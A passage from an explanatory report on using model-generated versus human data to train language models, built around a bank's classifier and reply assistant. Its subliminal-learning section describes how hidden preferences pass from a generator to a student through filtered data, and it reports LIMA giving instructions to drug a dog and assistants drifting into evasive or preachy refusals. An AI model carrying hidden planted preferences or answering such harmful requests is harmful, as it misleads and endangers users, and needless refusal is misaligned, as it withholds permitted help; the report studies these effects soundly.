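The uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, but it misses the true share if that share is anywhere near 24%. The corrected interval is a little narrower than the one from human labels alone. To match its precision with only human labels, the bank would need about 300 instead of 200. The extra 100 would cost about $8.50, while the 10,000 machine labels cost about $10. So with a model that gets 12% of messages wrong, the machine labels are barely worth having for this purpose. If it got only 4% wrong, they would add as much precision as more than 600 extra human labels.

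*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies every machine label in the formula by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ it is never less precise than an estimate from human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.64, which narrows the margin to 4.2 points. The machine labels then add as much precision as about 190 extra human labels would.

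If staff choose the 200 messages because they are interesting, or reuse the examples from the prompt, the measured lean will be wrong. A related method, design-based supervised learning, lets the bank check difficult messages more often, as long as it knows each message's chance of selection and weights the message accordingly. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested this method on 18 social science tasks and found little bias, with confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so careless staff would carry their own lean into the answer.

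For regressions that relate the labels to other variables, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to label 5% to 10% of the texts, which would be 500 to 1,000 of the bank's 10,000. But in tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections reduced false effects to about the expected rate while missing many more real effects than uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

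### Machine labels for training a student

From the correction, the bank learns that about 6% too many of its messages have a complaint label, but not which ones, so it can't use the correction to clean up a training set. A student model can still learn from labels with some random errors, because most messages about double charges will have the right label. Consistent mistakes, such as labeling every politely worded complaint a question, should do more harm.

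In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) deliberately mislabelled some of the 2,818 messages used to train a small classifier. With 10% of the labels wrong at random, they detected no loss of accuracy, though they couldn't rule out a loss of up to 1.7 points. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points with 20% wrong at random and by 8.7 with 40%. When 20% were wrong and each wrong label was the option most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. These are single runs on messages that a language model wrote and labelled, so the exact figures may not carry over to real messages. The 7.4-point loss may also be slightly too high, because Khan and Misri used the test messages to work out which options were easy to confuse.

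A language model's mistakes are probably closer to the damaging kind. ChatGPT's two runs agreed over 90% of the time, so it mostly made the same mistakes twice. Even so, Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, found that students trained on GPT-4's labels did about as well as students trained on human labels across 14 classification tasks. The datasets came from password-protected archives, so GPT-4 is less likely to have seen them. In the substitution experiments, students trained on generated texts often did much worse than that, which suggests that the generated texts caused much of the loss, although the tasks were different.

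The 24 disagreements in the bank's sample of 200 are therefore worth reading one by one. If most of the 18 messages wrongly labeled as complaints turn out to be polite questions about fees, the bank can add a rule to the prompt and relabel the whole archive for about $20. It then needs a fresh random sample to test the change, because it wrote the rule to fit the old sample. If managers later use the student model's output to report monthly complaint counts, they will also need human labels for a random sample of each month's messages, because the student will have learned any bias that remains in the machine labels.

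## Comparing the texts: how generated data differ from human data, and what students inherit

Students learned about as well from GPT-4's labels as from human ones, but often much worse from model-written messages. The bank wants to know what is wrong with those messages. Researchers have compared generated texts with human ones, and have looked for things students learn from generated texts besides the task.

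### Four measures of a collection of texts

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2026) compared human and generated answers to the same questions from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 requests with human-written answers. Twelve models, from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, each answered either all of the questions or a quarter of them.

The models' answers averaged 243 tokens, while the human answers averaged 79, and half of those had 44 or fewer. A bank that trains a student on generated replies will therefore probably get long replies unless its prompt sets a limit.

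Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a particular model to predict. It comes from the same average log probability that Meng and colleagues used to rank CTRL's texts:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers from other models of about its size, and 7.0 on human answers. Low perplexity on its own answers is expected, but the 2.6 means that models from different companies write much more like one another than like people.

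Self-BLEU measures how many short runs of words a text shares with other texts in its collection, or with other parts of itself. Schaffelder and Gatt subtracted it from 100, so a higher score means more varied wording. Human answers scored 89, and the twelve models scored between 76 and 86. These scores measure repetition within single answers, and longer answers have more room for repetition, so length may explain part of the gap.

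Vocabulary growth is the rate at which new words keep appearing as a collection gets bigger. It usually follows a curve called Heaps' law:

number of different words = K × (number of tokens)^β

For the human answers, K was 12.5 and β was 0.618. For GPT-4o, K was 21.0 and β was 0.557. At 10,000 tokens, the curves give about 3,700 different words for the human answers and 3,500 for GPT-4o. At a million tokens, they give about 64,000 and 46,000. So the bank may well find 200 generated messages as varied as real ones and still end up with a set of 20,000 that is less varied than real ones.

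Semantic distance measures how far apart texts are in meaning. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then averages the distance between pairs of lists. Here the human answers scored 0.97 and the generated ones 0.95, a small difference, probably because both sets answer the same questions.

### One generator or four

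Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 13,500 of the questions, changing only the source of the answers. In the table, "one generator" means a Llama model of the student's size. "Four generators" means that this Llama model and three others of similar size each answered a quarter of the questions. The original Llama's perplexity on a student's answers is low if the student writes in a narrow, predictable way. The student's perplexity on human answers measures how well it predicts what people write, and lower is better.

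| Student | Answers used for training | Original Llama's perplexity on the student's answers | Student's perplexity on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 8.33 |
| 8B | One generator | 1.26 | 11.04 |
| 8B | Four generators | 1.38 | 6.88 |
| 8B | People | 2.68 | 4.34 |
| 70B | No fine-tuning | 1.20 | 5.94 |
| 70B | One generator | 1.15 | 5.86 |
| 70B | Four generators | 1.26 | 4.42 |
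| 70B | People | 2.41 | 3.68 |

Answers from one generator made both students' writing slightly less varied, and answers from four generators made it slightly more varied. Human answers changed it far more. The human test answers came from the same collection as the human training answers, which favours the students trained on human answers.

A weakness of the comparison is that the single generator was always a Llama model, so these students were learning from a copy of themselves. The gain from four generators may come from using several, or just from including some that weren't Llama. A test with one non-Llama generator would have separated the two explanations.

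Fine-tuning on either kind of data can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Examples that are too easy

A dataset can have a rich vocabulary and still contain little that a student model needs to learn. Lago and colleagues, who found in their substitution experiments that human data worked much better than generated data, also tracked individual examples through training. At each stage they recorded the probability that the student assigned to the right answer. An example is easy if this probability stays high, hard if it stays low, and ambiguous if it keeps changing, as it probably would for "Why have you charged me twice?"

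Most of the generated film reviews and emotional tweets were easier than the human ones. Gemma 3 27B, the largest generator, produced no hard examples for the emotion task. Lago and colleagues showed the generators ambiguous human examples and asked for more like them, but no style of prompt consistently changed the mix of easy and hard examples.

Easy human examples were still useful. On the five-point film reviews, a student trained on the easiest third of the human data scored 56.5, close to the 58.1 from the full set. Students trained on the easiest third of the generated reviews scored between 17.6 and 38.6, depending on the generator, compared with 38.3 to 43.0 for the full generated sets. Random guessing would score about 20. The easiest generated reviews are probably near-stereotypes, such as a five-star review that is all praise, and a student needs few of those. Near-duplicates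 were also common, and the researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as they kept.

### More variety doesn't always make better training data

Several methods make generated texts more varied. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, generated comments for about 7,500 YouTube videos, using 35 models from nine providers. For each video they used either one model or about 15. They prompted the models with the video's details, either alone or with assigned topics and attitudes, such as a technical comparison or a joke. Using many models with assigned topics and attitudes gave the most varied comments overall, though human comments were still more varied. Changing one model's temperature and similar settings hardly increased variety. Models from the same provider wrote alike, so adding more models after the first few added little variety.

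They also trained a small emotion classifier on each kind of comment and tested it on human comments. Its F1 score was 0.64 after training on human comments, 0.63 after training on one model's comments, and 0.64 after training on comments from many models with assigned topics. The extra variety in the last set made almost no difference to the classifier. Training on human and generated comments together gave 0.66.

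Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, found a similar mismatch at Autotrader, a British website for buying cars. Their student turns a typed request into search settings such as make, price and mileage. Six models wrote the training requests using nine kinds of prompt, and the researchers trained one student on each kind. Prompts that asked for different sentence forms, such as fragments or questions, produced the most varied wording. Yet sentence forms alone raised the student's F1 score only to 76.9, from 76.0 with a plain prompt. Prompts that described the shopper's personality and supplied vague adjectives such as "reliable" hardly increased the variety of word pairs, but gave a score of 79.4.

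Some of the variety came from errors. Every student got the same 927 requests wrong, and three judge models rated 37% of these as not matching the search they were written for, usually because the request left out a condition. If the search has a price limit of £5,000 and the request doesn't mention it, the example trains the student to add a limit that the request doesn't state. The share of mismatches was 28% for personality prompts and 38% to 42% for prompts that varied sentence form.

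Similarity to the human test requests predicted the students' scores much better than variety did. It ranked the nine kinds of prompt in roughly the same order as the scores (a correlation of 0.80 in strength, where 1 would be the same order). But when Ventirozos and colleagues measured similarity to real customers' requests instead, the correlation fell to 0.35. Most of the test requests came from annotators who had read a description of a shopper, and the requests averaged 14 words overall. Real customers' requests averaged fewer than five, and almost half were one or two words long. No one tested the students on the real requests, so the best prompt for actual customers is unknown. The bank will have the same problem if it asks its staff to make up test messages.

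Generated data can also vary in ways that don't help students. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems written by a model. One set used 10,000 human seed problems and 100 personas, and the other used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The set with many personas had varied stories but few kinds of reasoning, since a pilot counting bolts and a baker counting rolls may be doing the same sum. It scored higher on a standard embedding-based measure of diversity (24.5 against 22.0, on samples of 10,000). But students trained on it reached 38% of a reference model's accuracy on unfamiliar tests, against 55% for students trained on the set with many seeds.

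Jung and colleagues proposed a measure that depends less on wording. For each example, they compute the direction in which training on it would move a small model's weights, and then measure how varied these directions are. Their measure rated the set with many seeds as more diverse. It also ranked many training sets of 100,000 problems, all drawn from one pool, in nearly the same order as their students' results, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.75 for the embedding measure.

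Other studies differ on how well diversity predicts student performance. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026), a diversity score had a correlation of 0.97 with students' accuracy across seven sets of generated arithmetic problems. The sets differed in how many human problems had served as seeds, so more diversity meant more kinds of problem. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested generated data for training detectors of bad behaviour in models. Adding diversity to the usual quality score improved predictions of the detectors' performance, but the correlation was never above 0.49. Ashok and May found that even diverse generated data did worse than human data.

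A diversity score therefore seems useful for comparing datasets made in similar ways, but unreliable for comparing different methods. For the bank, 50 real complaints are probably worth more than 5,000 persona-written complaints about the same double charge.

### Does a generator pass on its mistakes?

Generated data could make a student's existing mistakes worse, especially if generator and student are the same model. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, using a known shortcut. Models that learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another often answer "yes" if the two share their words. This usually works, but "The manager thanked the customer" doesn't follow from "The customer thanked the manager". A test called HANS consists of cases like this, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

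Zhang and Pavlick trained separate copies of Llama 2 7B as students and generator. They trained the students on between none and all of the 391,722 human examples from MNLI, then trained each student further on up to 73,080 examples, either generated or human. They expected generated data to raise scores on ordinary questions and lower them on HANS.

This was clear only for the student that had started with 20,000 human examples. In most cases, though, human data helped more on HANS than generated data did, or harmed less. On ordinary questions the two kinds of data were about equally good when the set was large enough, so an ordinary test set would not have shown the difference.

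Comparing the texts helps to explain why the damage was limited. Pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first were about twice as common in the generated data as in the human data. But the answer was "yes" for 92% of those pairs in the generated data and 90% in the human data, so the generator had copied the shortcut without making it much stronger. When the researchers built a set in which shared words always meant "yes", accuracy on test pairs meant to catch this shortcut fell towards zero.

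This result covers one shortcut, one round of training and one old model, whose generator had learned from hundreds of thousands of human examples. The section on training on a model's own output discusses repeated rounds. A generator working from an instruction alone might exaggerate a pattern more, as GPT-3.5 did when it put "only" into so many BoolQ questions with the answer "no". To check for this, the bank could find the words that appear mostly under one label in the generated messages and see whether the same is true in real ones.

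### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Besides shortcuts, a student can inherit a generator's preferences, even from data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

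Cloud and colleagues concluded that the generator and the student must share a starting model. They reason that because the two begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate the generator's outputs, even numbers, moves its weights toward the generator's. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would have no particular connection with owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with evidence that the internal shift behind a preference helps a model predict its own number lists more reliably than another model's.

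Later work suggests that sharing a starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) trained small models under many settings and counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every comparison student did. When generator and student had the same starting model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the typical success raised the animal's probability by 35 percentage points. When they differed in both initial weights and the order of pre-training data, 19% succeeded, and the typical success raised it by less than one point.

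Part of the signal can simply be how often the generator uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the generator's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In one family of models, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so a model told to love dogs must use some numbers slightly more often than usual. In another family, it kept only 5% to 36%.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving generator, Feng and colleagues found that a student named the cat 3% of the time after they fine-tuned all its weights, but 87% of the time when they froze those weights and trained only the smallest possible add-on, a low-rank adapter. Adapters are popular because they take little compute to train. Feng and colleagues also got the effect by fine-tuning all the weights on far more data, so Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go too far when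 they conclude, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that adapters cause it. Nief and colleagues did show that the effect can be fragile. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard text as in training, and in 13% without that text, compared with 9% before training.

Ordinary text can carry preferences too. In a variant that Feng and colleagues studied, a generator with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the country. Students still pick up the preference, and here they can do so even from an unrelated model. This is probably because the filtered answers keep subtle traces that people and models can often spot.

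Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmless preferences that researchers planted on purpose. A classifier that can answer only "complaint" or "question" can also barely express a preference. The risk is more realistic for a student that writes replies. If the bank's generator is instructed to be enthusiastic about the premium account, the student may inherit that enthusiasm even if every reply that mentions the account is deleted. It would be safer to leave the instruction out, and to ask the trained student open questions about the bank's products before customers use it.

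## Records of how assistants were trained: how much human data developers still use

Inherited preferences matter most in a model that writes freely, such as an assistant that answers the bank's customers. Some developers have published what data they used to train their assistants and how much of it people wrote, so the bank can look at these records before building its own.

These records are observational evidence. A developer usually trains one assistant on one mixture of data and doesn't train a second copy without the human data to see what it added. Assistants also differ in their pre-trained models and in how developers tested them, and developers decide what to disclose. So the bank may learn that a good assistant was trained on 1,000 human examples, but not whether 100 would have been enough. Some developers also ran controlled comparisons, which deserve more weight.

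### What people did for InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. Training had three stages, each with its own prompts:

| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors did | What the data trained |
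|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | Wrote a good answer to each prompt | GPT-3, to imitate the answers |
| Rankings | 33,207 | Ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt | A separate reward model, to predict which response people prefer |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing | The model from the first stage, to write responses that the reward model scores highly |

The prompts in the last row came from customers, and nobody labelled them.

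The number of prompts is a poor measure of the work. For many of the demonstrations, a contractor wrote one instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", with several tweets and answers. The researchers then made several training examples from it by using one pair as the question and the others as worked examples. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. In total, they come to only about 620,000 tokens, including those kept for validation. The rankings contain more information than their number suggests, because ranking four responses compares 6 pairs and ranking nine compares 36. The 33,207 rankings therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

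Human raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3's 71% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the model trained on demonstrations alone 73% of the time. This last comparison nearly isolates the effect of the rankings, and it suggests that they added a lot.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two large public collections, including the one used to train T0. Raters preferred these models to the demonstrations-only model less than 30% of the time, although the public collections were about 80 times larger than the set of demonstrations. The public collections mostly cover tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. If the bank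 wants a model to write replies, a few thousand replies will probably help more than a million labelled sentences.

### Are a thousand examples enough?

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that an assistant needs far less data than this. Their superficial alignment hypothesis was that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it the style of its answers. If this is right, a small set of good examples should be enough, so they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, without rankings or reinforcement learning.

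People wrote all of these examples, most of them for other purposes. The set has 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 tasks from a research collection, and 200 examples the researchers wrote themselves in a uniform tone. They took only highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and dropped those that were too short, too long or written in the first person.

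Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's response equal or better 65% of the time against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 58% against Google's Bard, and 43% against GPT-4. The assistants were built on different pre-trained models, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training data.

LIMA is a LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen human examples. When they fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, crowd workers preferred LIMA's responses more often. However, the OpenAI model dated from 2022, and people had selected the two sets of examples with different levels of care.

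LIMA's thousand examples also contained a lot of text. The answers averaged over 1,800 tokens for the wikiHow articles, and all the answers together come to about 685,000 tokens. InstructGPT had nearly 13 times as many demonstrations, but their answers contained slightly less text in total. The comparison is rough because the two projects counted tokens differently, but it makes the results look less contradictory.

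Zhou and colleagues also tested what made the examples work, using a smaller LLaMA model and having ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the grades. Training on filtered instead of unfiltered answers raised the grades by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than the same number of wikiHow examples, which all ask "how to" questions, though the two sources differ in other ways.

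LIMA was weak where its training set had few or no examples. The set contained no multi-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations LIMA stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 conversations, the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. The set had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. When a user said they wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog, it recommended a drug and gave instructions. A bank's assistant would need many more examples of what not to do.

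The test prompts may also have suited LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 themselves. They split into two groups to keep the training and test prompts apart, but they acknowledge a lot of contact between the groups. They also warn that LIMA is less reliable than commercial products and can give a poor response by chance.

### Copying the style of a stronger model

The LIMA result depends mostly on what people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, when they fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models were GPT-2 and LLaMA, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, and the training data were up to 150 million tokens of conversations that users had posted online.

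Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the student models scored no higher than before fine-tuning, and sometimes lower. Training on more conversations didn't raise their scores.

On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the scores were:

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
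|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 generated questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations lowered both students' scores, while training on the 6,000 targeted examples raised the larger student's score by 7 points, closing most of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. The targeted examples were generated from ten questions in the test's own validation set, so part of the gain may come from learning that answers should be only a few words long.

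The student models picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA without fine-tuning also gave a list 13% of the time. The student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when given the same question again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms in a neat, confident list, but the explanation was completely wrong.

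Gudibande and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues mostly agree that fine-tuning brings out what a model already knows. They disagree about how much that achieves, partly because Zhou and colleagues' model, LIMA, started from a model five times larger than Gudibande and colleagues' largest student model, and because Zhou and colleagues didn't focus on factual tests. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger pre-trained model improved results much more than adding conversations did.

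They add that training a model to copy answers containing facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. This fits the later finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate. If the bank keeps its fees in the prompt, the training examples only have to teach the model how to reply.

### A thousand worked solutions

The claim that imitation can't improve a model's ability is less well supported for reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions with long worked solutions from Google's Gemini, and the model's mathematics scores rose sharply.

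The researchers began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics problems from websites. Gemini wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each. The researchers then removed faulty items and every question that either of two smaller models could answer, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, and fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The table compares the fine-tuned model with others of the same size trained on solutions from stronger models. AIME is a competition for strong school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. Both columns show the percentage of correct answers.

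| Model | Worked solutions in training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the student went from 8 correct to 15, and its lead over Sky-T1 is two problems. The seven-problem gain is large enough to take seriously. It is also consistent with the targeted imitation that worked for Gudibande and colleagues, because the training questions resembled the test and the student was a much better model than LLaMA. Gains on the science questions were smaller, perhaps because those questions depend more on knowledge.

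Choosing the 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered AIME scores by around 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted the student model to learn how to reason. GPT-3 had similarly improved a lot after training on its own often faulty answers.

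Still, DeepSeek's model, trained on 800,000 examples, solved about seven more AIME problems than s1, which was trained on 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on 1,000 examples could match it.

s1's developers also raised its AIME score to 56.7% without more training, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that models score higher with more reasoning whether or not they have trained on such solutions, mostly because cutting the reasoning short lowers their scores. This finding doesn't affect s1's gain from 8 problems to 15, which came before "Wait" was added.

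s1 therefore needed hardly any new human writing, but it depended on human work at two removes. People had written most of the questions, and Google had trained the model that solved them. Qwen had also been through instruction tuning, so the 1,000 examples were an addition to an existing assistant. Anyone who counts only the 1,000 will underestimate what the result needed.

### Letting a model judge the answers

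The largest human contribution to InstructGPT was the rankings, and a model can supply these too. The best-known method for doing this was developed at Anthropic by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in *Constitutional AI*. The "constitution" is a short list of written principles, such as a request to choose the response that a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give.

The method has two stages. In the first, the model corrects its own answers:

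1. The researchers give a helpful assistant a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant, which has had no training to refuse, suggests an app.
2. They ask it to criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from 16. It replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. It now advises against the idea.
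4. After up to four rounds of criticism and rewriting, they fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage replaces the human rankings. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful request. Another model is given both responses and a randomly chosen principle, and it estimates the probability that each response is the better one. These probabilities become the training labels for a preference model, which does the same job as InstructGPT's reward model. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

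Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison favoured the new method, however, because the standard for judging answers had changed. When the company collected the human labels, workers had tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer answers that explained the objection. With too much training, the new assistant also became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

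"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) replaced human labels with a model's labels only for harmlessness. The training data included 182,831 comparisons that a model had labelled for harm and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, which made up 43% of the total. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful requests, and the assistant that criticised its own responses had learned to be helpful from human feedback.

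Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a controlled comparison, which most records lack. They trained the same small Google model in the same way on preference labels from either people or a larger Google model, PaLM 2 Large, and had people judge the results. Because models tend to favour a response for its position, the researchers asked PaLM 2 Large for each judgement twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the two.

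| Task | What people judged | Human labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the model before reinforcement learning | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies | Preferred to the model before reinforcement learning | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless replies | Rated harmless (64% before reinforcement learning) | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the model trained on machine labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, so the two were about equally good. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much. When the labelling model was no bigger than the model being trained, the summaries were still nearly as good, and people preferred them to the original model's 68% of the time. Training on both kinds of labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

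These results are for old models and tasks that are fairly easy to judge. A machine judge can also have biases, such as a preference for long answers, which the student will learn to satisfy. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) extends the correction for machine labels to preference data and reports better results than simply mixing human and machine preferences.

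Lambert describes how developers have since extended AI feedback by having models also grade answers against a rubric, a written list of things a good answer should contain. The grades serve as rewards in subjects where no program can check the answer. The bank could write a rubric for its replies, with items such as "states the fee correctly" and "tells the customer how to appeal", more easily than it could collect thousands of rankings.

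### The human and generated parts

Disclosed training recipes differ in how much they rely on people. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the one that relies on them least, which built an assistant called Dromedary from LLaMA with fewer than 300 lines of human input. LLaMA generated instructions and answered them by following 16 written principles, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The first version's answers were too brief, so they prompted it to write longer ones and trained a new copy on those.

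| Model | What people supplied | What models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Answers to 12,725 prompts; rankings for 33,207 | The responses that people ranked |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness; 42,496 harmful requests; the principles | 182,831 comparisons for harm; 140,335 harmful requests; the rewritten answers |
| LIMA (2023) | All 1,000 prompts and answers | Nothing |
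| Alpaca (2023) | 175 seed tasks | 52,000 examples |
| Dromedary (2023) | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles, 5 worked examples | All the training instructions and answers |
| s1 (2025) | Most of the 1,000 questions | The solutions |
| Neurograf v1, Romanian (2026) | The web pages that supplied the topics | Requests and answers |

The rows aren't a random sample, so they can't establish a trend, and academic projects have more reason than companies to try doing without human data. The rows do suggest that writing answers is the easiest human work to replace, since models now do much of it while people still choose the questions, write the principles and decide what counts as good.

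The totals in such tables need careful reading. Sun and colleagues list 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT, which matches the sum of its three sets of prompts and so includes 31,144 that nobody labelled. Their own figure of under 300 lines excludes LLaMA's pre-training text, just as the other totals exclude pre-training text. They also note that assistants such as Alpaca inherit a dependence on human data from the model that wrote their answers. Alpaca needed only 175 human-written tasks because OpenAI had already paid for human feedback to train that model.

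Commercial developers disclose less about how they train their assistants. Sun and colleagues could give no total for ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Claude, and according to Muennighoff and colleagues, OpenAI didn't publish how it trained its first reasoning model, o1. Olmo 3's later-stage training data contains 45 billion tokens, about 60,000 times as much text as LIMA used, but a token count doesn't show how much of it people wrote. Small published training recipes are therefore evidence that an assistant can work with little human data, but only weak evidence that the strongest assistants do.

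### What the human part costs

Prices for human data are easier to find than any company's total spending. Banerjee and colleagues estimated a price of $1.30 per human judgement, and their machine judgements cost one cent each. At those prices, labelling the 182,831 harm comparisons for Constitutional AI would have cost about $238,000 with people and about $1,800 with a machine. Lambert's example of a small contract, at $500,000, would buy about 385,000 human judgements at $1.30 each, about a fifth more than the 318,127 human and machine comparisons in Constitutional AI combined.

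These prices are for ordinary judgements. Expert work costs more, so developers have reason to keep it for what a model can't easily supply or check. The s1 pool includes 182 questions from a Stanford doctoral exam in probability, with handwritten solutions that contain difficult proofs. InstructGPT's contractors had to pass a test on recognising sensitive content, and even after training they agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

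The price of human training data doesn't reflect all of the burden on the people who produce it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes workers who label data, rank responses and test models for harmful behaviour, often with long exposure to disturbing material. The annotators' judgements shape what the model treats as a good answer, but a client or project manager often decides which values they should apply. The bank would be that client and would have to decide, for example, whether a good reply apologises before the facts are known.

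The bank's staff could write 200 examples by hand, including awkward cases such as a customer who asks how to get into a relative's account. The 200 answers that the LIMA researchers wrote average 334 tokens, or roughly 250 words, and would take about 28 hours to type at 30 words a minute, plus time to think. If the bank's replies run to 100 words, typing 200 of them would take about 11 hours. A strong model could then draft several thousand more in the same style. The time this saves would be best spent checking the drafts for facts, because a confident reply with the wrong fee is the kind of mistake that Gudibande and colleagues' raters missed.

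## Training on a model's own output: model collapse, and what a checker adds

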